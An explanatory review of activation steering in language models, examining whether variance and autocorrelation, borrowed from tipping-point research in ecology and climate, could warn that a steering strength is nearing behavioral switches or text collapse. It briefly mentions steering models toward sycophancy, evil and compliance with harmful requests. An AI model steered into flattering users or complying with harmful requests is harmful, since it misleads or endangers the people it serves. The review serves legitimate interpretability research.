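# Tipping-point indicators as warnings of behavioral collapse in activation steering

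## Activation steering, behavioral collapse and the case for an early warning

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to a reply, without changing the prompt or the model's trained weights. Depending on the vector, the model may flatter its user, refuse more requests or answer in another language. The steering strength, α, sets how much of the vector is added. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains that α is difficult to choose because the intended behavior does not appear if it is too small, and the model's performance degrades beyond repair if it is too large.

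Ecologists and climate scientists face a similar problem. A lake can take in fertilizer for years and then quickly turn from clear to murky. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each value in a series and the next) are the main statistics that can rise before such a change, because the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. They are generic indicators, since computing them doesn't require a working model of the lake. The question is whether the same statistics, computed on a steered language model, could warn that α is nearing a point where behavior changes abruptly or the text breaks down.

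### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this process produces a reply.

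Within one round, each token position starts out as a vector of several thousand numbers. This vector passes through a stack of blocks, often around thirty in the models that steering researchers use. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. Each part takes as input a copy of the vector normalized to a standard size, then adds its output to the original vector. The vector is therefore a running sum of the blocks' outputs so far, and researchers call it the residual stream.

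After the last block the model normalizes the sum once more and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits yᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

With only three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Steering acts partway up the stack. To find a vector for some behavior, a researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows the behavior and one that lacks or opposes it, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. Averaging within each set gives two mean vectors, μ₊ and μ₋. The steering vector is the difference between them, v = μ₊ − μ₋. On any new prompt, the model then runs as usual except that at this layer

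h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at a token position. Suppose the stream held only two numbers, with means of (3, 1) for the first set and (1, 2) for the second. Then v = (2, −1). A new prompt with h = (4, 4) moves to (6, 3) at α = 1 and to (10, 1) at α = 3. A negative α pushes the other way. The later blocks process the shifted vector as they would any other, and a different next-token distribution comes out at the end.

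The best-known version of this method comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used multiple-choice questions with two answers, A and B, only one of which shows the behavior. Each question appears twice, once ending in each letter, so the two prompts differ by a single token. They took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer letter and averaged it over many pairs, which is the same as subtracting the two means. In one demonstration, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. When the sycophancy vector is added at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, Llama 2 generates a reply calling this a great idea, while a multiplier of −2 produces a reply that declines to recommend the diet.

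Averaging cancels what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, wanted or not. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A vector built from mean activations then pointed largely along the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.85, where 1 means the same direction). Raising α on such a vector strengthens the topic as well as the behavior.

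### Why α in one paper is not α in another

Because every block normalizes its input, the added vector's length relative to the residual stream matters more than its absolute length. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle to a residual vector of length 10 turns the residual vector by about 27 degrees. If the residual vector has length 100, the same addition turns it by only about 3 degrees.

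The norm, or length, of the residual stream varies widely across layers and models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that norms also grow with model size, and that researchers still conventionally report coefficients in raw units. Norms can differ substantially even between nearby layers. In one model in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the activation norm that scales the push was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same grid of coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24.

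The length of v varies too. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares difference-of-means vectors with vectors from a probe, a simple classifier that separates the two sets of activations. On two of the three models tested, the probe vectors needed an α roughly twenty times larger for a comparable effect. On the third, the range of α that worked for probe vectors was more than twenty times smaller than on the other two. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model under the same protocol, and attributes the gap mainly to different scaling conventions for the two models' feature vectors.

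Some researchers avoid raw coefficients and state α as a fraction of the residual norm. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, do this for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the same symbol stands for quite different things:

| Work | What one unit of α stands for | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | the averaged difference vector | 2 and −2 in the dessert example |
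| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | the difference-of-means vector | up to 200 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | the average residual norm at the layer | 0.5 in one experiment |
| Xenos and colleagues | the norm of each steered token's own activation | the best-scoring value from a grid of strengths |

A conversion exists for anyone who knows the two lengths. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines a relative strength

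η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector as applied and r is the average norm of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. The figures in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), on a model that handles both images and text, show how much hangs on the convention. At layers 22 to 24 the residual norms ran from about 244 to 391 and the steering vectors' norms from 33 to 59. If one unit of α means one length of the steering vector, α = 1 gives an η of roughly 0.14. If it means one length of the residual stream, α = 1 gives an η of 1, a push about seven times as large.

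Even η measures only the size of an intervention. When Raj replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same length, the average effect on the target behavior fell to almost nothing, so two interventions with equal η can have very different effects. The number of positions steered also matters. Panickssery and colleagues steer every position after the user's prompt, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer the positions in the prompt. A statement like "the model breaks at α = 8" therefore means little without the model, the layer, the vector and its length, and the positions steered.

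### What can happen as α rises

Suppose a user asks a model how to boil an egg, and a researcher repeats the question at increasing steering strengths. Three things might happen, and an early warning would serve a different purpose in each case.

The first is gradual loss of quality. At a low strength, the reply gives clear steps and a cooking time. At a slightly higher strength, it leaves out the cold water at the end. At a still higher strength, it repeats a step and gets the time wrong, but a patient cook could still use it. Researchers track such losses with test scores or with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Raj steered four models at settings chosen to lower scores on three standard tests by no more than three percentage points, and their perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles still rose by 6.6% on average.

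A behavioral switch looks different because the model's replies stay coherent while its behavior changes. If the vector points toward refusal, the model might explain how to boil an egg at one strength, but at a slightly higher strength reply in fluent English that it cannot help with that request. This may be exactly what the researcher wanted. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. By steering a single token position, they made a Llama model refuse to say why the sky is blue. They also used a vector that runs from English to Chinese to change the language of the next token.

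In a collapse, the output becomes unusable. The model might answer the egg question with "egg egg egg egg" until it hits a length limit, break off after two words, or write a paragraph about property tax. Fan and colleagues count failures of this kind as over-steering and give the example of a reply that trails off into a string of emojis. Tests without free-text answers can also miss collapse. The settings in Raj's study had been selected using multiple-choice questions, yet 12 of 288 matched sets of written replies contained at least one reply that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

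Perplexity alone is a poor detector of collapse. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes repetitive collapse, with output such as "contentment contentment", from incoherent collapse, in which some models drift into other languages. Incoherent text has very high perplexity, above 2,400 in one case, but repetitive text can have low perplexity because a repeated word is easy to predict.

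The switch in behavior and the collapse can also happen together. *Genesis Steering* (2026) steers a model toward complying with harmful requests, and its tables list the compliance rate separately from the rates of degenerate and off-topic replies. A reply can count as both compliant and degenerate, so a study needs to report both compliance and text quality to show the change in behavior and the damage to the text.

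### The argument for tipping-point indicators

To find a safe strength, researchers usually try many values of α, generate full replies at each, and have a person or a second model grade them. For difference-of-means vectors alone, Fan and colleagues tested 45 strengths for every combination of prompt, concept and model. Their full dataset contains 1.4 million graded replies. The best strength for one prompt or concept may also fail for another.

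Generic indicators would offer a way around this. The researcher would raise α in small steps and, at each step, record some quantity that fluctuates in the model or its output. If the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of that quantity began to climb, the researcher would stop before anything broke. Nobody would need graded examples of failure or advance knowledge of where the threshold lies. The case for such a procedure rests on four premises:

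1. The model's behavior changes abruptly at some steering strength.
2. It does so because a stable state loses its stability.
3. The model fluctuates, and a researcher can sample it in a way that reveals slower recovery.
4. The resulting signal separates real approaches to an abrupt change from harmless ones, with error rates low enough to be useful.

The case for an early warning depends first on collapse being abrupt. If quality declined only gradually as steering grew stronger, a user could measure it directly and stop when the loss became too great.

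The second premise is that the collapse comes from a stable state gradually losing its stability. A stable state is one that a system returns to after a small push, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If someone slowly flattens the bowl, the marble takes longer and longer to return, until there is no bottom to return to. The indicators detect this slowing. Many abrupt changes happen without it. A vending machine drops a can when the last coin brings the total up to the price, and watching its fluctuations one coin earlier would not reveal that the drop was near.

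The third premise is that something keeps disturbing the system and that someone measures it often enough to observe its recovery. This is needed because a marble lying still gives no sign that its bowl is flattening. Weather disturbs a lake, and an ecologist can sample the water every week. For a language model, a researcher must first decide what counts as time (the layers within one round, the tokens within one reply, or something else) and what supplies the disturbances.

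A signal that passes all of this can still be too unreliable to act on. Variance also rises when the disturbances get larger, even if no abrupt change is near. A researcher who acted on that false alarm would needlessly give up part of the usable range of α. A missed warning, in which the change comes without any indicator rising first, would let broken text reach the user.

Evidence for one of the four premises does not establish any other. A sharp jump in a model's refusal rate would not show what caused the jump. Proof that a stable state had vanished would not show that its weakening could have been detected, and a clean rise in variance before a single collapse would not establish the error rates. The procedure requires all four premises to hold, and they might hold for behavioral switches but fail for collapse, or the reverse. The following sections test them in turn.

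## How behavior changes as steering strength rises

A dose-response curve can test the premise that behavior changes abruptly at some steering strength. A researcher raises α in steps and measures the model's behavior or the quality of its text at each step. Theory predicts smooth curves for a single next token. Experiments on whole replies have found both gradual and sudden changes, though some of the sudden ones may result from how the researchers measured behavior.

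### What theory predicts for the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved their main results for a much simpler model than the ones people steer, with no attention or feed-forward layers. Each context (the text so far) has one vector h, which a single matrix turns into logits. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after any context of its own concept and a lower one after any other context. The trained model is assumed to reproduce these probabilities exactly. Real text mixes concepts, and an abstract concept like honesty doesn't correspond to a fixed list of words, so the results are a better guide to the shape of the curves than to the values of α at which they change.

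For each token z, let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after contexts that show the target concept, minus the same average after contexts that lack it. Adding αv to h then turns the original probabilities p(z) into

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(α·M(z)) / Σ_y p(y) · exp(α·M(y))

As α rises, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average of M. But raising α also shifts probability toward tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising and exceeds the M of one token after another. The probability of most tokens therefore rises, peaks and then falls. It rises throughout only for the tokens with the highest M, and falls throughout only for those with the lowest.

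Suppose a researcher steers a model toward depression and only three tokens are possible: "the" with M = 0, "gloomy" with M = 1, and "despair" with M = 2.

| α | "the" | "gloomy" | "despair" | "gloomy" or "despair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 28% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 59% |
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 87% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% |

"Gloomy" peaks at about 35% near α = 2.2, then falls as "despair" becomes more likely. The probability of the whole concept, shown in the last column, only rises, along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If x is the logarithm of the odds of the target concept against everything else, the concept's probability is ½ · (1 + tanh(x/2)), which is the logistic function in another notation, and x grows with α. The probabilities of other concepts mostly fall. Under their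 limit formula, the probability of any concept without an extreme value of M goes to zero at very large α, although their text says it returns to its unsteered value.

They also work out the damage to the model's predictions. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next, so a higher value means worse predictions. Near α = 0 it grows as

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M across next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the damage, and the damage begins at the smallest strengths without any threshold.

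One result for very large α applies to real models. Each later block normalizes its input, so its output stays bounded however large αv becomes. If everything else in the residual stream has length 100 and αv has length 1,000, the sum points within about 6 degrees of v. At length 10,000, it points within about 0.6 degrees. The final normalization then leaves little except the direction of v, so the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. The model approaches this collapse gradually as α grows.

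Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest searching for a good strength between zero and α⋆, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. Their theorems don't establish where α⋆ lies or whether the output changes abruptly there.

### Where eleven real models depart from the theory

Tests of the predictions covered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion, and twelve steering concepts, such as joy, evil and medicine. The rise and fall in individual tokens' probabilities appeared consistently. At a steering strength of α = 200, a few tokens dominated, and for evil the most likely tokens included "horrifying" and "murderous". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U shape around zero steering strength in every model and leveled off at large strengths.

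The predicted S-shaped curve for whole concepts held up less well. The test used 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at each strength, and a judge model marked whether each reply showed the concept. The paper reports that the prediction held more often than not. It failed more with steering at early layers, and the curves were less clean for hard concepts like lying. In some runs, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the replies degenerated.

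Steering Gemma 3 1B toward evil made the share of "evil" replies rise, dip and rise again as steering strength increased. This pattern was partly due to a judging error. At the lower strengths, the model produced words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions with counterexamples removed most of the early spike.

The original instructions told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A reply that repeated "murderous" fifty times would have passed. These curves therefore can't show where the text collapsed, and the writing could break down suddenly even when the curve for the concept is a smooth S-curve.

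### Sudden changes in whole replies

A reply can be hundreds of tokens long, and one bad token can lead to more. A theory of single tokens doesn't account for this, so evidence about collapse has to come from complete replies.

The largest collection is ASTEER, the dataset of graded replies that Fan and colleagues built to train a predictor of steering outcomes. Its 150 concepts are split evenly among surface features (such as writing in capitals), conversational moves (such as asking a clarifying question) and broader matters (such as persona or topic). The researchers steered three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, on the same 50 prompts, using 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for probe vectors, and generated one reply for each combination. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, labeled a reply under-steered if the concept was missing, successful if the reply answered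 the prompt coherently and showed the concept, and over-steered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently. On a sample of 600 replies, its labels agreed well with those of human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Pooled over all concepts and prompts, the results change gradually as the steering strength α rises. The share of under-steered replies falls, the share of over-steered replies grows, and the share of successful replies rises and then declines. The success rate is low at every strength. Overall success rates range from 10.7% to 23.2% across models and methods, and steering succeeds least often for surface features.

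Concepts respond quite differently as α increases. Some go from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of α, with hardly any usable strengths in between, while others change slowly and leave a broad working range. The prompt also affects the response, but less than the concept does.

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines failures in open-ended replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse, in which the reply breaks off early, and sets numerical criteria for each. Across seven behaviors relevant to alignment, it identifies conditions that trigger abrupt collapse. Vulnerability varies with the behavior and the direction of steering, so a strength that is safe for steering a model toward a behavior may be unsafe for steering it away. Steering only the early tokens of a reply reduced collapse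 while keeping the intended effect, which suggests that continuing to steer throughout the reply causes some of the collapse.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports a third set of sweeps, covering nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. It expresses steering strength as a fraction of the residual norm and applies the vector at every layer. The study describes three characteristic strengths: a flip point where the emotion changes, a sweet spot, and a collapse point. It recommends starting at about 0.005 in all the models.

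The same range of steering strengths can switch behavior in one model and cause collapse in another. The sharpest switch was in GPT-2, steered from aggressive toward calm. Between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, an outside classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, while joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. The text stayed fairly readable at 0.05, where perplexity was 1.7 times its value at 0.005. Between those two strengths, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, and fell from 60.5 to 19.6 in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model as the output became repetitive.

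### Why a steep curve is not a bifurcation

Even a sudden change needn't involve the loss of a stable state. The cleanest steep curves in the steering literature come from Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*. They studied how seven models represent temporal horizon, the time scale that a prompt implies. Some prompts named it outright ("this afternoon", "in five years"), while others only described an activity that takes a short or a long time. The researchers raised a steering coefficient c from 0 to 1 in ten steps and fitted the logistic curve

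P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (c − c₀)))

where c₀ is the coefficient at which the probability reaches one half and k is the steepness. They did this for each layer and both kinds of prompt, 468 fits in all. The median R² was 0.99999, which is as close to a perfect fit as anyone could ask for. Steepness roughly tripled from the shallowest quarter of the layers to the deepest, from a median of 10.7 to 34.1 for prompts that named the time scale and from 4.7 to 15.7 for the others. At k = 10.7 the probability climbs from 10% to 90% over about 0.41 of the coefficient's range. At k = 34.1 it takes only 0.13.

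The fit is less surprising than it looks, because P(long) appears to come from a probe applied to the final layer rather than from the model's text. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of activations and passes it through a logistic function. If steering moves that sum in proportion to c, the curve will be logistic by construction. Also, with steps of about 0.1, only one or two measurements fall on the steep part of the deepest curves.

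More importantly, a logistic curve can be as steep as you like without any state losing its stability. Take a quantity x that moves over time toward a target set by α:

dx/dt = S(α) − x

where S is a logistic function with steepness k. For every α there is exactly one long-run state, x = S(α). If something pushes x away from it, the gap shrinks as e^(−t), and it does so at the same rate whether k is 10 or 10,000. A researcher who raised α through the steep part would see x change enormously and its recovery not slow at all.

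Compare this with

dx/dt = α + x − x³

For α between about −0.385 and 0.385, this system has two stable states with an unstable one between them. Suppose x starts in the lower stable state, which lies at −1 when α = 0. As α rises, the lower state and the unstable one approach each other. At α ≈ 0.385 they meet at x ≈ −0.58 and vanish (a fold), and x jumps to about 1.15. The rate of recovery from a small push is 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at α = 0 to zero at the fold, so here there is a slowdown to detect. The jump is also hard to undo, because x stays in the upper state until α falls to −0.385.

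The two systems can look identical on a coarse plot, but they differ in whether a single α can produce two outcomes, whether the result depends on where the system started, and whether recovery slows. An ordinary steering sweep tests none of these. It starts every reply afresh from the prompt at each strength, so it cannot show whether a model steered up to α = 5 behaves differently from one steered back down to it. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe are one candidate for stable states in a language model, but a steep dose-response curve is not evidence for them.

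The term "tipping point" adds to the confusion, because *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a change in which token ranks higher in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt offers a reassuring answer A and an unsupportive answer B and ends just before the answer letter. As the steering strength α rises, the logit of A minus the logit of B climbs continuously, and the ranking flips when this difference crosses zero. In the main example this happens near α ≈ 0, which implies that the unsteered model already gave the two answers nearly equal logits. Random vectors and vectors orthogonal to the steering vector left the difference flat, so the effect is specific to the direction. But the ranking can flip without any abrupt change in the logits. Ismail and colleagues treat the ranking as a coarse indicator, and they measured only the next token.

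Gupta and Shenk found a false critical point when they compared layers with steering strength fixed at zero. Physicists often detect phase transitions using the susceptibility, a variance multiplied by the size of the system. In several models it rose above a million near the output, as it might at a critical point. But activation norms grow with depth, by factors of 5 to 192 depending on the model, and larger activations have larger variances. The Binder cumulant, a statistic that doesn't depend on scale, peaked in the middle of the network and stayed below 2/3, the value that two sharply separated states would produce. They concluded that the models pass from one representation to the other in a smooth crossover.

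### How a measurement can create or hide a jump

The evidence for the GPT-2 flip comes from five steering strengths, with none between 0.01 and 0.02. The two anger readings fit a vertical jump, but they also fit a logistic curve that falls from 90% to 10% over a strength increase of 0.007, about three quarters of the gap between the measurements. Distinguishing the two would require steering at intermediate strengths, such as 0.012 and 0.014. A coarse grid can also miss a concept's working range if that range is narrower than the spacing, so that the replies seem to go straight from under-steered to over-steered.

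Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can also turn a small, smooth change in probabilities into a jump in the text. The GPT-2 sweep used this method. In the three-token example above, greedy decoding would write "the" at α = 2.1 and "despair" at α = 2.4, although the probability of "the" falls only from 37% to 28% between those strengths and that of "despair" rises from 28% to 38%. Once the first word differs, everything after it may differ too.

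A yes/no judge can also make a gradual decline in quality look sudden. Suppose a reply's coherence drops by 5 points out of 100 at each step of α, and the judge accepts anything at 50 or above. The verdict then goes from pass to fail in one step, although coherence fell no more at that step than at any other. Sampling can also flatten the beginning of a curve. If a concept appears in 1% of replies, 32 samples will miss it about 72% of the time. The concept therefore seems absent until it becomes fairly common, and then seems to arrive quickly.

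Averaging over prompts has the opposite effect and can make sudden collapses look gradual. Suppose 50 prompts each collapse instantly, at thresholds spread evenly between α = 4 and α = 9. The average success rate then falls steadily, by 2 percentage points for every 0.1 of α. Thresholds probably do vary between prompts. In the theory, the strength at which a token peaks depends on the context, and *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reports coherent text without collapse from a method that adjusts the strength to each input instead of fixing it in advance.

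An average can't be steeper than the steepest curve that goes into it, though, so the sharp ASTEER concepts are more informative than the smooth overall curves. If the labels for a concept change within a small range of α across 50 prompts, most of those prompts must change within that range. We still can't tell from the three-way labels whether the text broke down suddenly or declined steadily past the judge's limit. To find out, researchers would need to test each prompt separately at closely spaced strengths, generate many replies at each strength and give each reply a graded quality score. ASTEER has closely spaced strengths but only one reply, with one label, per setting. For now, the first premise looks plausible for some combinations of model, behavior and direction and wrong for others.

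### Angle and norm in place of α

How abrupt a change looks also depends on what is on the horizontal axis. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream, and α mixes the two. When the steering vector is at right angles to the residual vector, Raj's relative strength η fixes both effects:

| η | Angle turned | New norm / old norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
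| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 |
| 4 | 76° | 4.12 |
| 8 | 83° | 8.06 |

Raising η from 0 to 1 turns the vector by 45 degrees. Raising it from 4 to 8 turns the vector by only 7 degrees but nearly doubles its norm. A breakdown spread over η from 4 to 8 would therefore look gradual when plotted against η and sudden when plotted against the angle. Whether a bifurcation occurs does not depend on the choice of axis. If a stable state vanishes at some α, it also vanishes at the corresponding angle, because relabeling the axis does not change how many states there are.

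Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first found that the information about a concept is in an activation's direction, not its norm. Simple classifiers trained on activations scaled to a norm of one recognized sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well as classifiers trained on the raw activations, while classifiers that had only the norm did little better than guessing.

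The norm still affects whether the model can write. The researchers compared two methods that turn each activation to the same angle. One restores the original norm, while the other lets it grow, as ordinary addition does. At large angles, restoring the norm led to much higher perplexity and a greater loss of general ability. With the angle fixed at a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, raising the norm 20% above its original value cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered behavior stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers hypothesize that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the concept.

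This is a good reason to report angle and norm alongside α, but it also makes it harder to rely on a single number as a warning. Text may break down at a boundary that depends on both angle and norm, and different steering methods would reach it through different changes in the two. A warning calibrated on ordinary addition might therefore fail for a method that holds the norm constant. Even with a single method, these changes vary between tokens because residual norms differ. Aparin and Gaintseva found that residual norms vary much more from text to text in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models. Their sweep used four angles and four norm scales, which is too few to tell whether quality drops suddenly as either one changes.

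A sweep could keep α as the control and record the angle and norm ratio that each token reaches. Both take little compute, since the activations are already in memory.

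## Critical slowing down and the statistics that measure it

Slower recovery from small disturbances, which physicists call critical slowing down, might show that a stable state is about to vanish. A steep dose-response curve cannot show this. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) reviewed work on lakes, climate, epilepsy and financial markets and argued that critical slowing down should precede many kinds of abrupt change, whatever the system is made of.

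### Why recovery slows near a fold

Close to a fold, a change of units turns the equation of almost any one-variable system into

dx/dt = μ − x²

where μ is the remaining distance to the fold. As α rises toward its critical value, μ falls toward zero.

While μ is positive, x stops changing at two values, √μ and −√μ. Between them the right-hand side is positive, so x rises toward √μ. Above √μ the right-hand side is negative, so x falls back toward √μ, which is therefore a stable state. Below −√μ, x keeps falling and does not return, so −√μ is the edge of the safe region. As μ shrinks, the two values approach each other, meet at μ = 0 and then vanish.

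Now push x slightly away from the stable state and write y for the displacement, so that x = √μ + y. Substituting gives

dy/dt = −2√μ · y − y²

For a small push, y² is negligible and y shrinks as e^(−kt). The recovery rate is k = 2√μ, which falls to zero at the fold (μ = 0). At μ = 0.25 the rate is 1, and the system loses half its displacement in 0.69 units of time. At μ = 0.0025 the rate is 0.1, and the same recovery takes 6.9 units.

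The warning comes late because the recovery rate scales with the square root of μ, the distance to the fold. The rate halves only when μ has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, which means the system has already covered three quarters of the distance. In a transcritical bifurcation, where two states meet and exchange stability instead of vanishing, the rate is proportional to the distance and halves at the midpoint.

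### From recovery rate to variance and autocorrelation

Most people who watch a lake or a climate record cannot push it and time its return. They rely on disturbances that happen anyway. Suppose that one random shock with variance σ² hits the system per unit of time, and that an observer records x just after each shock. Between shocks the displacement shrinks by a factor φ = e^(−k), so

yₙ₊₁ = φ · yₙ + shock

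This is a first-order autoregressive process, AR(1) for short. Its lag-1 autocorrelation is φ itself. Its variance V follows from the fact that each step multiplies the old variance by φ² and adds σ². In the long run the two effects balance, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

The table sets σ² = 1, so the last column states the variance as a multiple of the variance of a single shock.

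| μ | Recovery rate k | Autocorrelation φ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 |

Both statistics rise because, when recovery is slow, each value keeps most of the previous one and old shocks add up before they fade. The variance stays almost flat for most of the approach and then climbs steeply.

These formulas hold only while the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the unstable state, which is 2√μ, or 0.1 at μ = 0.0025. At that μ, shocks with a typical size of 0.01 produce fluctuations with a standard deviation of about 0.023, and the approximation is good. With a typical shock size of 0.05, the standard deviation would be about 0.12, and the system would almost certainly have tipped before μ got that low.

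Scheffer and colleagues show the pattern in a model of a harvested population. At a low maximum harvest rate of 1, the population has a standard deviation of 0.016 and a correlation of 0.76 between successive values. At a rate of 2.6, just short of the fold at about 2.604, the standard deviation rises to 0.091 and the correlation to 0.90.

Variance depends on the size of the shocks. At μ = 0.25, doubling σ² raises the variance from 1.16 to 2.31, a bigger increase than the system would show after covering three quarters of the distance to the fold. Autocorrelation doesn't change when the shocks grow, but it depends on the sampling interval Δt, because φ = e^(−kΔt). A system far from the fold (k = 1) sampled ten times per unit of time has an autocorrelation of 0.90, the same as a system close to the fold (k = 0.1) sampled once per unit of time. For this reason, Lenton, Livina and colleagues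 (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, treat an upward trend in autocorrelation as the signal and ignore the autocorrelation's absolute level. Sampling too rarely hides the trend. At one sample per ten units of time, the three values in the table become roughly 0, 0.01 and 0.37.

Real systems have many variables, and most of them do not slow down. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, explain that near a bifurcation the behavior of a system with many dimensions converges to a space with only a few. There it follows the same simple equation as every other system with that type of bifurcation, which is why generic indicators are possible. But the observer has to measure something that includes the slow direction. In a system with 1,000 independent directions that all recover at k = 1, slowing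 one of them to k = 0.1 raises the variance along that direction nearly fivefold but raises the total variance by less than half a percent.

Slower recovery also doesn't prove that a fold is near. Consider dx/dt = α − 0.1x − x³, which has exactly one stable state at every α. As α goes from −0.175 to 0, the recovery rate falls from 0.85 to 0.1, then climbs back to 0.85 at α = 0.175. Near α = 0, x responds very strongly to small changes in α, but no state vanishes and the change is fully reversible. Scheffer and colleagues accept this and describe the indicators as signs of a broad class of thresholds at which small forces cause large changes. That may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid a sudden change, but a rise in the indicators is not evidence of a bifurcation.

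### How many data points a rise needs

An observer can only estimate φ from a finite series. With n points, the standard error of the estimate is about √((1 − φ²)/n). For n = 50, this is 0.13 at μ = 0.25 and 0.11 at μ = 0.0625, so the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 0.17. The true difference is 0.24, or 1.4 standard errors. Two estimates from an unchanged system would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

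Fifty points per estimate are too few to detect the rise reliably, even three quarters of the way to the tipping point. About 105 points are needed at each setting for the rise to reach two standard errors.

Variance does worse in such a series. With 50 points, the rise from 1.16 to 1.58 is only about 0.8 standard errors. Neighboring values resemble each other, so each new one adds little information, and the problem grows as the fold approaches. At φ = 0.90, 50 successive points estimate the variance about as precisely as 5 independent ones would. The later rise in the table, from 1.58 to 5.5, is only about 1.1 standard errors because the second estimate is so imprecise. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) reports a similar pattern in simulations, using indicators estimated without assuming a particular model. The indicators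 generally rose before a transition, but their uncertainty became large as it approached.

An observer who can hold the system at a fixed μ can avoid this loss by taking samples far apart in time. Each sample then counts fully toward the variance estimate, but the samples no longer have usable autocorrelation.

### The usual procedure

Most applications have only one long record, during which conditions drift. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) explains how to analyze such a record and demonstrates each step on simulated data. The data came from the same harvesting model, with the harvest rate rising steadily over 1,000 time steps and measurement error added. The population collapsed at about step 970.

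They first cut the series off at step 970, because the collapse itself would dominate every statistic. They also checked that the points were evenly spaced and that none were missing. Filling gaps by interpolation can create false autocorrelation, because the interpolated points resemble their neighbors.

The next step removes the slow trend. The population declines as harvesting rises, and neighboring values in a declining series are alike even if recovery is fast. Dakos and colleagues smoothed the data with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its surroundings, and subtracted the resulting curve. A very wide filter leaves some of the trend in place, while a very narrow one follows the fluctuations and subtracts them too. With narrow filters, the standard deviation in this example sometimes appeared to fall as the collapse approached.

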